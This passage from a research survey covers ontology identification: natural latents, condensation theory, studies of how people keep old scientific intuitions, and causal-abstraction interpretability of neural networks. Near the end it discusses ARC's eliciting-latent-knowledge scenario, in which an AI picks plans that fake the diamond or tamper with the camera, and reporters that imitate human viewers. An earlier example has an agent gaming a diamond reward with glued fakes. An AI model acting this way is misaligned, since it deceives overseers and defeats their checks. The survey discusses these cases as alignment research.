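The regions have to be large enough to give an accurate estimate of temperature. In an ideal gas of single atoms, an estimate from the energies of 100 atoms is typically off by about 8%, compared with about 0.08% for a million atoms. The gas also has to be in equilibrium. If a heater is warming one side of the room, the two regions have different temperatures, and we can't infer a single temperature for the whole room from either one.

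### Diamond

For diamond, the two parts can be the halves of a stone that is either diamond or glass. If the agent can test only properties such as hardness, it can tell from either half which material the stone is. "Diamond" is then redundant, and every adequate finer model will determine it.

Now suppose the agent can also count isotopes, and some of the diamonds are natural while others are enriched in carbon-12. Half of a one-carat diamond contains about 5 × 10²¹ atoms, so the agent can measure the share of carbon-13 almost exactly from either half. "Diamond" no longer mediates, because finding little carbon-13 in the left half is evidence that there is little in the right. The natural latent over the two halves must now include the isotopic composition. But "diamond" is still redundant, so any model that explains how the halves are related still determines it.

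| Category | Can either half reveal it? | Must every adequate finer model determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond or glass | yes | yes |
| Natural or enriched isotopes | yes, if the agent can count isotopes | yes, in that case |
| Which atoms on the left are carbon-13 | no, only the left half can | no |
| Mined or grown in a laboratory | only if its origin left traces in both halves | only in that case |

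The theorems therefore show that both the old category and its subdivisions survive refinement. An agent that wants diamond can still count all of it, and an agent that now values only enriched diamond can identify that. Neither theorem gives a reason to prefer one goal to the other. The last row also explains why the theorems may not help someone who values a stone's history. If the stone's origin left no trace in it, two models could agree about everything in both halves while only one recorded where the stone came from.

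### Person

For a person, the two parts could be what someone observes of an acquaintance on Monday and on Friday. Identity is redundant because the face, voice and memories observed on either day reveal who the person is. Identity alone doesn't mediate between the two days, since an illness or a quarrel on Monday may also affect Friday. But because it is redundant, a model of cells or particles that fully explains how the two days are related must determine who the person is.

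This would reassure someone who feared that persons would vanish from a physical description, but it doesn't help with Parfit's cases. Over an ordinary week, having the same body and having the same psychology are effectively one variable, since either day reveals both. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two natural latents over the same parts are interchangeable in this way. A machine that copied people would separate body from psychology, but it would also change what one should expect on Friday, and the theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions.

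Whether chimpanzees count as people also remains open. Either day's observations show whether the acquaintance is a human or a chimpanzee. That is enough to compute whether the acquaintance is a "person" under a definition that includes chimpanzees or one that excludes them, so both definitions survive.

### Where the guarantee stops

New physics often changes predictions. The discovery of isotopes, for example, changed what chemists expected when they weighed lead from different ores. But Richards and Lembert's two values differ by only about 0.36%, so a chemist whose measurements were accurate to 1% could have kept the old prediction. An agent can sometimes make its old and new models agree in the same way, by describing its observations more coarsely. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists who want their concepts to outlast a theory should use natural latents over parts of the world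 that the theory predicts correctly. It is hard to know beforehand which parts those are.

Exact natural latents are also rare. They require a quantity that can be computed with certainty from each part alone, and the two parts must be independent once that quantity is known. Suppose two laboratories each test one half of a stone. Each reports "diamond" half the time, and their reports agree 90% of the time. Since every combination of reports can occur, no informative quantity can be computed with certainty from each report alone. Using the first report as the latent satisfies the independence condition, but the second report leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Using no latent leaves about 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained.

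Repeating the tests would help if the laboratories' mistakes were independent, just as longer batches help Carol. For the same reason, Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing 1,000 rolls of a die into two batches of 500 instead of treating each roll as a separate part. A single roll provides little information about the die's bias, and the error limit grows with the number of parts.

A looser definition, which covers more cases, requires each part to provide as much information about the latent as both parts together, but that information does not have to determine the latent. Such latents, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic, are relatively easy to look for in data, as sets of three variables in which each mediates between the other two.

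In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, there is also one that each part nearly determines. Alfred and Jeremy report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw in one step. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair that step, but they published a new proof in August 2026. The error did not affect the two theorems about translation, because their proofs don't rely on this result.

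Even when the theorems apply, they guarantee only that the category is computable from the new model. Bob may use the complete state of the left half as his latent. His model then has no variable for diamond, only a long list from which someone could work out that the stone is diamond, and the theorems don't limit how difficult that calculation is. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to represent natural latents directly, because a natural latent is the smallest adequate summary and a system with limited capacity has reason to use one. This is plausible but unproven. They also acknowledge that agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents, as de Blanc tried to do with his map.

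A category's survival also does not show that the thing it was supposed to describe exists. If someone breaks a bar in two, either piece is enough to tell whether the bar was metal or calx. A believer in phlogiston would describe this as learning whether the bar contained phlogiston. Lavoisier's model still determines the same variable, but in that model it is whether the metal has combined with oxygen. The distinction survives, but someone who valued phlogiston itself must still decide whether to value the absence of oxygen instead.

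An agent's own actions can also undermine the guarantee, because conditional entropy weights cases by how often they occur. If the halves of a stone disagree once in a thousand times, this adds only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty. But an agent rewarded for diamond might discover that it can glue a thin piece of diamond to a piece of glass, and then make only stones like that. The latent would have been nearly natural for the stones the agent found, but not for the ones it made. Methods based on causal abstraction are a stricter test in this respect, because they compare what two models predict after an intervention.

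Finally, the theorems cover only what the agent could learn from its observations. No observation reveals whether the sealed box in the earlier example holds diamond or glass, so an equally predictive model may omit its contents. A finer model is more likely to keep the happiness of a stranger if it resembles the happiness of people the agent has met, because the general category then appears in many observations. But the theorems don't guarantee that the model will represent the happiness of a particular stranger who leaves no trace on anything the agent observes.

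### Condensation

An agent's model normally contains many categories, some broader than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with the whole system of categories at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk whose clerks answer questions from a known list. Each notebook at the desk is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerk fetches.

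A notebook on differential equations, for example, should have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If each subject had its own copy of the material, a visitor who asked about both would need both copies. Putting everything in one dense notebook would be just as wasteful, because the clerk would have to fetch all of it to answer a simple question. Dennett's test for real patterns favors a short description of all the data, while condensation also favors putting each piece of information where it will be useful.

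In the mathematical version, the answers are observed variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The length of a notebook is its conditional entropy given the notebooks that have all of its tags and more, since the clerk fetches those anyway. The total length of the notebooks fetched for a set of questions can never be less than the entropy of the answers. A system that reaches this minimum for every set of questions is a *perfect condensation*.

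In a small example from *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. Three words are then each chosen at random from two on that topic (cat and dog for animals, hammer and saw for tools). This makes four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. The table compares four ways of storing them.

| How the information is stored | Bits fetched for word 1 | For words 1 and 2 | For words 2 and 3 | For all three |
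|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic shared by all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the system that tags the topic with all three words reaches the minimum in every case. The third system contains the same concept but files the topic under too few words, so the clerk fetches it twice when a visitor asks about words 1 and 2.

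### The objectivity theorem

Eisenstat's central result concerns two people who organise the same variables in different ways. If both systems are perfect condensations, each latent in one can be computed from the latents in the other that apply to the same set of variables or to a larger set containing it.

The example shows why the larger sets are necessary. Suppose one person's private notebook for word 1 records whether the word is "cat or hammer" or "dog or saw", and another person's records whether it is "cat or saw" or "dog or hammer". Both systems are perfect, but neither notebook alone helps work out the other. Combined with the topic, either notebook identifies the word and therefore determines the other notebook. So a low-level category may seem to be missing from a new model until someone combines it with the categories above it.

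Theorem 6.8, the objectivity theorem, extends this to imperfect systems. It limits how much uncertainty about a latent in one system can remain after learning a chosen group of latents in the other. The limit depends on how well the observed variables reveal the latents, and on how strongly the latents are related in ways that their place in the system doesn't explain. Choosing a larger group can capture information that is attached to a neighbouring set of variables in the second system.

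Natural latents are a special case of condensation. If a set of variables has a natural latent, one can build a condensation by giving that latent every tag and putting what remains of each variable in its own notebook. Conversely, any good condensation yields a weaker kind of natural latent for each group of variables. This weaker latent can be worked out from all but one of the group's variables. If the group has no further internal structure, the condensation yields a full natural latent.

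Condensation therefore suits refinement better in one respect, because it can keep an old category and record a split beneath it. Suppose the questions are the results of a bonding test and an isotope test on each half of a stone. A latent for "diamond" would apply to all four results, and one for "enriched in carbon-12" only to the two isotope results.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests a universally correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain what different agents have in common. Demski finds that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't yet reflect this difference, since it also gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, apart from how they are encoded.

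### Data that do not condense

Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, because some data has a simple structure that doesn't divide into shared concepts. Suppose someone flips two fair coins, and a lamp lights up if they match. Any two of these three variables are independent, so no pair has any common information to put in a shared notebook. Three private notebooks take up three bits, but the minimum is two, because any two variables determine the third. A single notebook could reach that minimum, but it would be longer than necessary for a question about one coin.

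A version of the theory that uses computer programs instead of probabilities has a further difficulty. Gillen, in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, considers a string of random digits, 70% of which are 1s. The natural way to organise it is with one latent for the 70% and another for each digit. A digit carries only 0.88 bits of information on average, but a separate string for it must be at least one bit long, so 1,000 digits would take 1,000 bits when about 881 would be enough. The best system would then either ignore the 70% or lump digits together in arbitrary groups. Eisenstat proposes letting the top latent assign a probability to each possible value of the others, and measuring the others' lengths by those probabilities.

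The results also depend on the starting variables. Demski notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes some concepts. Kirchner applied the score to small language models and found shared concepts across word positions in the opening sentences of children's stories, where phrases such as "once upon a time" occur in the same place. In random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing every word separately. Those passages surely involve concepts, but the concepts aren't tied to particular word positions, such as the seventh or eighth. An agent could similarly fail to find "diamond" if it divided its observations in a way unrelated to stones.

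Kirchner did not test the objectivity theorem itself, which would require checking whether two systems with good scores contain the same concepts. Demski adds that the theory does not account for how much computation is needed, and that the rule about fetching every notebook with a relevant tag is hard to justify except by the results it makes possible.

### What remained unproved in 2026

By mid-2026 Eisenstat was working on conditions that would give a clearer match between two systems. The general theorem allows information to be spread over neighbouring latents, but someone who values diamond would want a single latent in the new model to correspond to diamond. He proposed a condition called *almost perfect condensation*, which requires that a large enough sample of the variables a latent applies to reveal that latent, and that the latents have almost no relations beyond those their overlapping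 tags account for.

If the latents also apply to clearly different sets of variables, the two systems are expected to match one-to-one. Eisenstat said such theorems were provable but had not yet published a full statement and proof. For the program-based version, researchers had worked through two particular cases and expected the general result to hold. Others had shown that a nearly perfect score implies both requirements, but the converse needs a stronger assumption about how much each observation reveals.

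Categories of similar size are harder to separate. The shape of a tree and the shape of one of its branches are different concepts, but someone may need to see the branch to judge the shape of the tree. The condition has to treat a latent as recoverable even when a few observations are missing, and the branch may be among those observations. The condition works best when the tree is much larger than its branches.

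Some processes have no natural dividing points. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, in which a point moves one step up or down at a time. One person might summarise the walk by its position at steps 100, 200 and 300, and another by its position at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each position in one summary is roughly predictable from a few positions in the other, but none matches a single position there. Eisenstat asks whether any theorem can do better here than match one latent to a few. The development of an embryo may be a similar case. If two biologists divided it into stages at different points, each could approximately reconstruct the other's stages, but neither would have to mark the moment that the other called the beginning of a person.

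## Experiments on which categories people and learning programs keep

De Blanc also asked how people reinterpret their own concepts in a new ontology. Psychologists have studied this in adults who learned science at school after years of believing something else. Young children tend to think that air is empty space and that plants aren't alive, and later learn that air consists of atoms and that plants are living things. If the new theory replaced the old one, adults should judge "air has weight" as easily as "bricks have weight".

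### Old theories under time pressure

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements about ten subjects as true or false, as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Childhood theories and science give the same answer for half the statements and opposite answers for the other half. On average, students correctly judged about 84% of the first group and 63% of the second.

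| Subject | Example of a conflict | Correct when the theories agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time for conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | "Air is composed of matter" (true) | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
| Heat | "Coats produce heat" (false) | 85% | 61% | 0.56 s |
| Living things | "Coral is alive" (true) | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s |
| Evolution | "Humans are descended from chimpanzees" (false) | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
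| Inheritance | "Immunity to chickenpox is heritable" (false) | 78% | 70% | 0.10 s |

The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in all ten subjects, and the difference in speed was significant in eight. The gap in accuracy was largest for matter, where the scientific theory comes closest to a refinement of the everyday one. The two psychologists published the full study as *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012). According to Scientific American, it tested 150 students.

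A simpler explanation for some of the errors is that the students had never learned the science. Their 47% accuracy on evolution was no better than guessing. The delays are better evidence that an old theory remains, because students were also slower on the conflicting statements they got right.

Shtulman and Valcarcel also concluded that theories people give up later in life interfere more. The gap in accuracy was a little larger for subjects people learn late (23 points) than for those they learn early (19 points). The response times are less clear, because the paper's text gives an average delay of 507 milliseconds for the late subjects, but its figures for those subjects individually average only 300, which is less than the 375 for the early ones.

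Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tested whether teaching could remove the conflict. They gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, and had them judge statements about both subjects before and after it. If the tutorial got students to think of the scientific category first, they should have become more accurate and faster. If it only helped them choose between two answers that both came to mind, they should have become more accurate but still needed extra time.

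The results fit the second prediction. Accuracy on conflicting statements in the tutorial's subject rose from 81% to 92%. The delay shrank from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it shrank about as much in the subject the students hadn't studied, so practice probably explains the change. In a separate experiment with 100 students, scientific diagrams shown between the statements also improved accuracy but not speed.

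Like the seven-minute lesson, long experience doesn't seem to remove the delay. Shtulman found it in 48 adults with an average age of 65, more than four decades after they had learned the science. Biology professors are also slower to classify plants as alive than to classify animals as alive. But Shtulman and Young point out that a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may not think about whether plants are alive any more often than anyone else does.

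Some of the delays may arise because coral is an unusual example of a living thing, and people are slow with unusual examples whatever they once believed. This explanation is less convincing for "the Earth revolves around the sun", which is a very familiar fact.

Studies of the brain provide separate evidence that science lessons don't erase childhood theories. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* reports that brain areas that help inhibit responses are more active when people reason about counterintuitive science, presumably because they have to hold back the intuitive answer. People with Alzheimer's disease, who often lose the ability to inhibit responses, return to childhood explanations even when they have plenty of time. For example, they may agree that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink.

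These findings support Wei Dai's suggestion that people cope with new physics by keeping their everyday model and using the new one for particular purposes. They also fit Yudkowsky's claim that feelings respond to the older picture of the world, but don't test it, because participants only judged whether statements were true. A delay also could not show which category someone ought to use, so a biologist's hesitation over plants is no reason to think plants matter less than she believes.

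People can also merge categories when they learn science. Occidental College, where Shtulman teaches, quotes him as saying that children consider the Sun and the stars completely different things. Someone who had valued only the Sun would have to decide, after learning that it is a star, whether to value every star.

### Whether a lookalike counts as water

Many philosophers agreed with Putnam that a liquid that only resembles water isn't water. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) explains that arguments like his led many of them to give up description theories of words like "water". An agent that followed these philosophers would keep its category by looking only at what things are made of.

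Other people's intuitions are less uniform. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe report that people use two sets of criteria, one based on a thing's familiar features and the other on its deeper causal properties. The lookalike counts as water only by the first. People also apply the old name more readily the more closely a new sample resembles the familiar ones.

In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon found that when early observers had described a kind wrongly, people's judgments about whether it exists vary with the context. They conclude that a word for a natural kind sometimes refers to whatever fits its description and sometimes to whatever people originally applied it to, depending on the conversation. Kitcher holds a similar view of "dephlogisticated air".

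If that is right, an agent can't decide whether to eliminate a category by finding the one correct theory of reference. Stich made the same objection. Mallon, Machery, Stich and colleagues criticise arguments throughout philosophy that depend on assuming such a theory.

People's use of two criteria for "water" could mean that the word is ambiguous. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) describes such a term as having two extensions, one fixed by superficial properties and the other by an underlying essence. People could also have a single category and weigh both criteria when deciding what belongs in it. Critics of the ambiguity view deny that the experiments support it.

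The difference would matter to an agent that learned its goal from people's answers. Moissanite, a crystal of silicon and carbon, looks much like diamond. Suppose the agent can make either one diamond or two pieces of moissanite of the same size.

| How the agent reads "diamond" | One diamond | Two pieces of moissanite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything with the right composition | 1 | 0 | diamond |
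| Anything with the right appearance | 1 | 2 | moissanite |
| One category, with appearance counting for 60% | 1 | 1.2 | moissanite |
| One category, with appearance counting for 40% | 1 | 0.8 | diamond |

If the word is ambiguous, the agent should ask its programmers which meaning they intended. If people weigh both considerations, the agent should instead ask how much weight they give each, because asking for one meaning would force them to give up something they care about.

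Even if everyone surveyed agreed, their answers would only show how people use a word. Putnam's liquid quenches thirst as well as water does, so a thirsty traveller has a reason to want it whatever she calls it. A chemist who needs H₂O for an experiment has no use for it, even if everyone else calls it water. An agent could learn from surveys what its programmers probably meant by "diamond", but not whether they would still want what they asked for once they understood the finer model.

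### Choosing a level of detail

In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) let people choose how finely to describe a small artificial world, whereas the experiments on water asked people to judge a discovery described to them. Seventy adults tried to work out hidden rules connecting a set of flasks. For example, changing one flask's temperature might change another's. Each property had 16 underlying values. Before each test, participants chose whether to see the results in two, four or eight categories. More categories gave more detail but noisier readings. After up to 20 tests, participants had to reach two goals, such as bringing a flask's weight to a certain level.

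Participants chose the medium level 43% of the time, the fine level 38% and the coarse level 19%. Between the first and last of four tasks, use of the medium level rose from 35% to 46%, while use of the coarse level fell from 25% to 17%. Since they chose the medium level only about a third of the time at first, they probably learned that it was useful rather than simply liking the middle option. Within a task, they tended to start with more detail and then drop some. When they returned to a property they had already tested, they switched to a coarser description more often than to a finer one (557 times against 430).

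People who used the medium level more also reached more goals, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.24, or about 6% of the variation between people) and doesn't show that using the medium level caused their success.

To explain these choices, Dai and colleagues propose a measure called *representational empowerment*. It scores a model by how much control the agent has over what the model can become. If U is a series of changes to the model and Z is the model that results, then

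R = max I(U; Z), over all ways of choosing U at random.

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing U provides about Z. The score is high if the agent's changes reliably lead to many different models. In practice, the researchers replace Z with the list of goals the agent can achieve using the resulting model, so changes that don't affect which goals it can achieve don't raise the score.

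For example, suppose an agent can either leave "carbon" alone or split it into carbon-12 and carbon-13. These two options have distinct results, so the first version of the measure gives 1 bit. If all the agent's goals treat the isotopes alike, the split doesn't affect what it can achieve, and the second version gives 0 bits. If the agent also wants a pure carbon-12 diamond and needs the distinction to make one, the second version gives 1 bit. The measure can therefore show that a split is useless for the agent's present goals. As with state abstraction, someone has to supply those goals first, so the measure can't show whether the agent should begin to value the isotopes differently.

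The researchers compared representational empowerment with information gain, which favours whatever reduces uncertainty most, and with environmental empowerment, which favours control over many states of the outside world. Representational empowerment best predicted people's choice of detail, while environmental empowerment best predicted which property they tested.

The advantage of representational empowerment was small, however. A model based only on participants' habits and general preferences improved on random guessing by 928 units of log-likelihood, and adding representational empowerment improved it by about 12 more. The researchers also tried 12 ways of reconstructing what participants believed at each step. Representational empowerment ranked first more often than any rival, but its median contribution was close to zero. The experiment is stronger evidence that people adjust their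 level of detail than that they use representational empowerment to do it.

### What the simulations found about transfer

Dai and colleagues then gave the rules to simulated agents, which learned five tasks and moved on to five related ones. Their F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of real connections an agent found with the share of its proposed connections that were real. Agents that chose their level of detail by representational empowerment and their tests by environmental empowerment scored 0.70 on the new tasks. The score fell to 0.43 when agents chose the level of detail by information gain instead, and to 0.38 when they chose it at random. Choosing the tests at random lowered the score less, to 0.51.

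The agents didn't always find the best level. They used the medium level for 63% of their choices when it was the most reliable, and the fine level for 97% when it was the most reliable. But when the coarse level was best for finding the rules, they still chose the fine level 91% of the time and scored 0.14, while agents restricted to the coarse level scored 0.52. Rewarding an agent for being able to reach more goals can therefore lead it to keep distinctions that make its model of the world worse.

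In another experiment, a language model invented categories and actions for two simple video games. One version of the program kept only the proposals that made enough additional goals achievable, while another kept every proposal that worked reliably. On new levels, the selective version succeeded 47% of the time in one game and 48% in the other, compared with 3% and 6% for the other version. The selective version kept general actions, such as getting a key and then moving on, and discarded ones tied to a particular square. These averages come from only three runs, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

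The selective program's worst failure came from eliminating a category too soon. One new level required it to put two pairs of objects next to each other. None of the program's practice goals had involved a relation between two objects, so it never gave the category "next to" enough credit to keep it, even when the language model had proposed it during training. The program succeeded less than 15% of the time. It had applied its own rule correctly, but an agent that expects its goals to become more detailed has a reason to keep some categories it can't yet use.

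### Merging and splitting roles

*RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that describes objects by what they do. The program plays variants of a survival game in which familiar objects can behave in unfamiliar ways. For example, cows may attack and stone may yield diamonds. A language model uses recordings of the original game to write a set of roles, such as "source of a resource", with rules for how each role behaves. Every role has parameters, such as which resource the object provides and which tool the player needs.

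In a new variant, the roles (the high-level categories) and rules stay fixed, but the program can revise which objects have which roles and parameters. If it predicts wood from a tree and gets coal, it first tries changing the parameter and still treats the tree as a source of a resource. It tries a different role only if no change of parameters explains what happened. A revision must also explain all the observations so far in that game better than the old description did.

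Across seven variants, the program earned an average reward of 6.5 with a small language model, compared with 2.5 for the best of five rivals. With a stronger model, the lead narrowed to 8.1 against 6.8. When the researchers prevented the program from changing objects' roles, its average with the small model fell to 4.9. In the variant that changed only the dependencies between tasks, this restriction reduced the reward from 6.8 to 1.4, so correcting parameters was sometimes far from enough.

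The researchers also gave the program false beliefs to test how well it could correct them. When up to 90% of its 30 role assignments were wrong at the start, it corrected all of them within 100 tests. Wrong parameters were harder to correct. When 90% of them were wrong at the start, about a third were still wrong after 300 tests, although the program's average prediction error had fallen from 51% to 15%. An agent can therefore predict quite well while many of its beliefs about its categories are false.

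The language model merges or splits roles earlier, when it first writes them. It may merge two roles if the same events trigger them, the same kinds of participants take part, and their conditions and effects have the same structure. Differences between individual objects then become parameters. It splits a role when part of the behaviour needs its own description. After merging roles, it checks that the new rules predict the same outcomes as before, with the same probabilities, for every recorded interaction.

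Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this check provides no independent evidence about inputs outside the record. The theorems about natural latents rest on a much stronger condition, that two models agree about every combination of observations. Suppose an agent has bonded, burned and weighed samples of carbon-12 and carbon-14. It could merge them into one role, "carbon", with weight as a parameter, and still predict every result. But carbon-14 is radioactive, and about 70% of it turns into nitrogen within 10,000 years. If the agent wanted its diamonds to last that long, it would have had reason to keep the two isotopes separate.

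More varied tests would catch this mistake, but Xiao and colleagues note that a finite record may fit more than one way of dividing objects into roles. The program can tolerate this ambiguity, unlike an agent whose final goal is diamond, because the game counts achievements and redrawing a category never changes the program's goal.

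## Experiments that map human categories onto trained neural networks

Anyone can read the roles in *RoleWorld*, because a language model writes them out as rules. Most neural networks have no such rules, only numbers in layers of units (neurons), so researchers who want to know whether a network uses a human category have to look for it in those numbers. Their task is much like that of an agent searching a new model for diamond, with the human categories as the old ontology and the network as the new model.

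A probe can show that a network contains information about a category, but the network may never use that information. *Causal abstraction* is a stricter test. Researchers write a simple high-level model with the category as one variable, and match that variable to a component of the network. The high-level model is faithful if it correctly predicts how changing the component affects the network's output.

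In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show that every such match combines three operations: ignoring some low-level variables, grouping others, and merging some of their values. For example, a chemist who keeps the category "carbon" ignores each atom's speed, groups each nucleus with its electrons, and merges the values "carbon-12" and "carbon-13".

They also discuss how coarse a variable should be, using an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck would be misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. By the same reasoning, "carbon" is a better explanation than "carbon-12" of why a diamond burns, but an explanation of why enriched diamond conducts heat so well has to mention the isotope. The best level of detail therefore depends on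 the effect being explained.

### Swapping one value between two inputs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a small task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one does. An obvious algorithm works out whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then checks whether L and R are the same.

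An *interchange intervention* takes an intermediate value that an algorithm computed from one input (the source) and inserts it while the algorithm processes another (the base). Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, and the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle.

| Run of the algorithm | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | true | false | false |
| Source | false | true | false |
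| Base with L from the source | false | false | true |
| Base with R from the source | true | true | true |

The answer to both inputs is "false", but the algorithm predicts "true" after either swap. A network that only copied the source's answer would fail this test.

Researchers then make the corresponding swap in the network. In a simplified version of a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, let a triangle be 0 and a square 3. One component stores p, the difference between the left shapes, and another stores q, the difference between the right shapes. The network calculates

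|p − q| − 0.9(p + q)

and answers "false" if the result is positive and "true" otherwise. For the base, p is 0 and q is 3, so the result is 0.3 and the answer is "false". With p from the source, both values are 3, the result is −5.4 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicted. The network has no variable with the values "match" and "no match", but p plays that role if one merges all its values above zero.

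The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, and so 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate value. The hand-built network gives the same answer as the algorithm after every swap.

An accuracy score means little without a baseline. If researchers had matched L to a component that has no effect on the answer, the network would always give the correct answer for the base. The algorithm predicts that same answer whenever L is the same in both inputs. With three equally likely shapes, L is the same (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 of the time, so a useless match would score about 56%.

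In trained networks, a category is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. For example, one neuron's activity might be u + v and another's u − v. Replacing either neuron's activity changes both u and v. But researchers can add the two activities and halve the sum to get u, replace u, and convert back. *Distributed alignment search* trains a rotation of the network's activity that makes such swaps work. Geiger and colleagues report that this method found the two-step algorithm in a network trained on the shapes task. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a large language model.

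*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement after every swap doesn't show where the network represents a variable. To show where, researchers also need to assign each high-level variable its own block of the network's variables.

### Maps that can fit anything

A rotation is a fairly simple map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The two strongest assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible output.

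Roughly, the result holds because a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. If a layer loses no information, its activity identifies the exact input, so the map can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's intermediate value from it. After a swap, the map can convert the new value into activity that makes the network give the predicted answer, because the layer can lead to any answer.

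The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the map, and it doesn't cover networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested both points by training maps of different complexity. In a version of the shapes task, the accuracy of linear maps fell substantially in the network's third layer, which suggested that the intermediate values were easier to find in earlier layers. With a complex non-linear map, the difference disappeared. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

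Their second task used sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate value, the order in which the names appear. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The smallest models never learned the task, yet a non-linear map scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly on that model from the start of training. Linear maps approached a perfect score only once the model had finished training.

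The untrained models had learned no categories. A perfect score on a trained network is therefore not evidence that the network uses a category if the same kind of map scores just as well on an untrained one. Similarly, an agent that searches its new physics for diamond and accepts any translation map that fits may conclude that its category has survived when the category came from the map.

One reply is that these maps are overfitted. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, the scores were low, but the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names. A test on unseen data can therefore miss the problem unless the data differ from the training set in a way that means memorisation doesn't help.

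Researchers could instead allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do. Geiger and colleagues worry that a rule against non-linear maps would exclude some real structure. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even linear maps can be too permissive, because they can link causally unrelated features that together imitate a causal variable. In one test, a rotation combined with a further linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

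*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits the size of its linear maps, and notes that more than one map can connect the same two models. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, still describes interchange intervention accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness. It can serve as one only relative to a stated class of maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing that class case by case, and admit they can't formally justify their own inclination towards linear maps.

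Researchers can choose the kind of map before the test, try it on an untrained network and check it on unfamiliar cases. A match that passes these checks is much better evidence than a high score alone that the network has kept the category.

### Reporters that translate or imitate

Similar difficulties arise when developers train a network to answer questions about what another network has worked out. In the standard account, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor uses camera footage and a plan to predict what the camera will show next. The AI then picks a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people.

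Some of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent these events somehow if it predicts the footage by working out what happens in the vault. To extract this information, developers could add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

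Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human categories. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is in the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted footage to infer what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
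|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | no | no | no |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | no | yes | none that people can be sure of |

If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes, much as the AI in Arbital's strawberry example learned to predict the button. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model and a human's, and relates it closely to ontology identification.

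Christiano and colleagues propose several remedies and look for a possible case in which each would fail. In one remedy, the person operating the vault tries to fool other people and then provides the labels. This would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who thinks of every trick a person could. In another, people learn more science with the help of AI, but training a predictor might still be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge.

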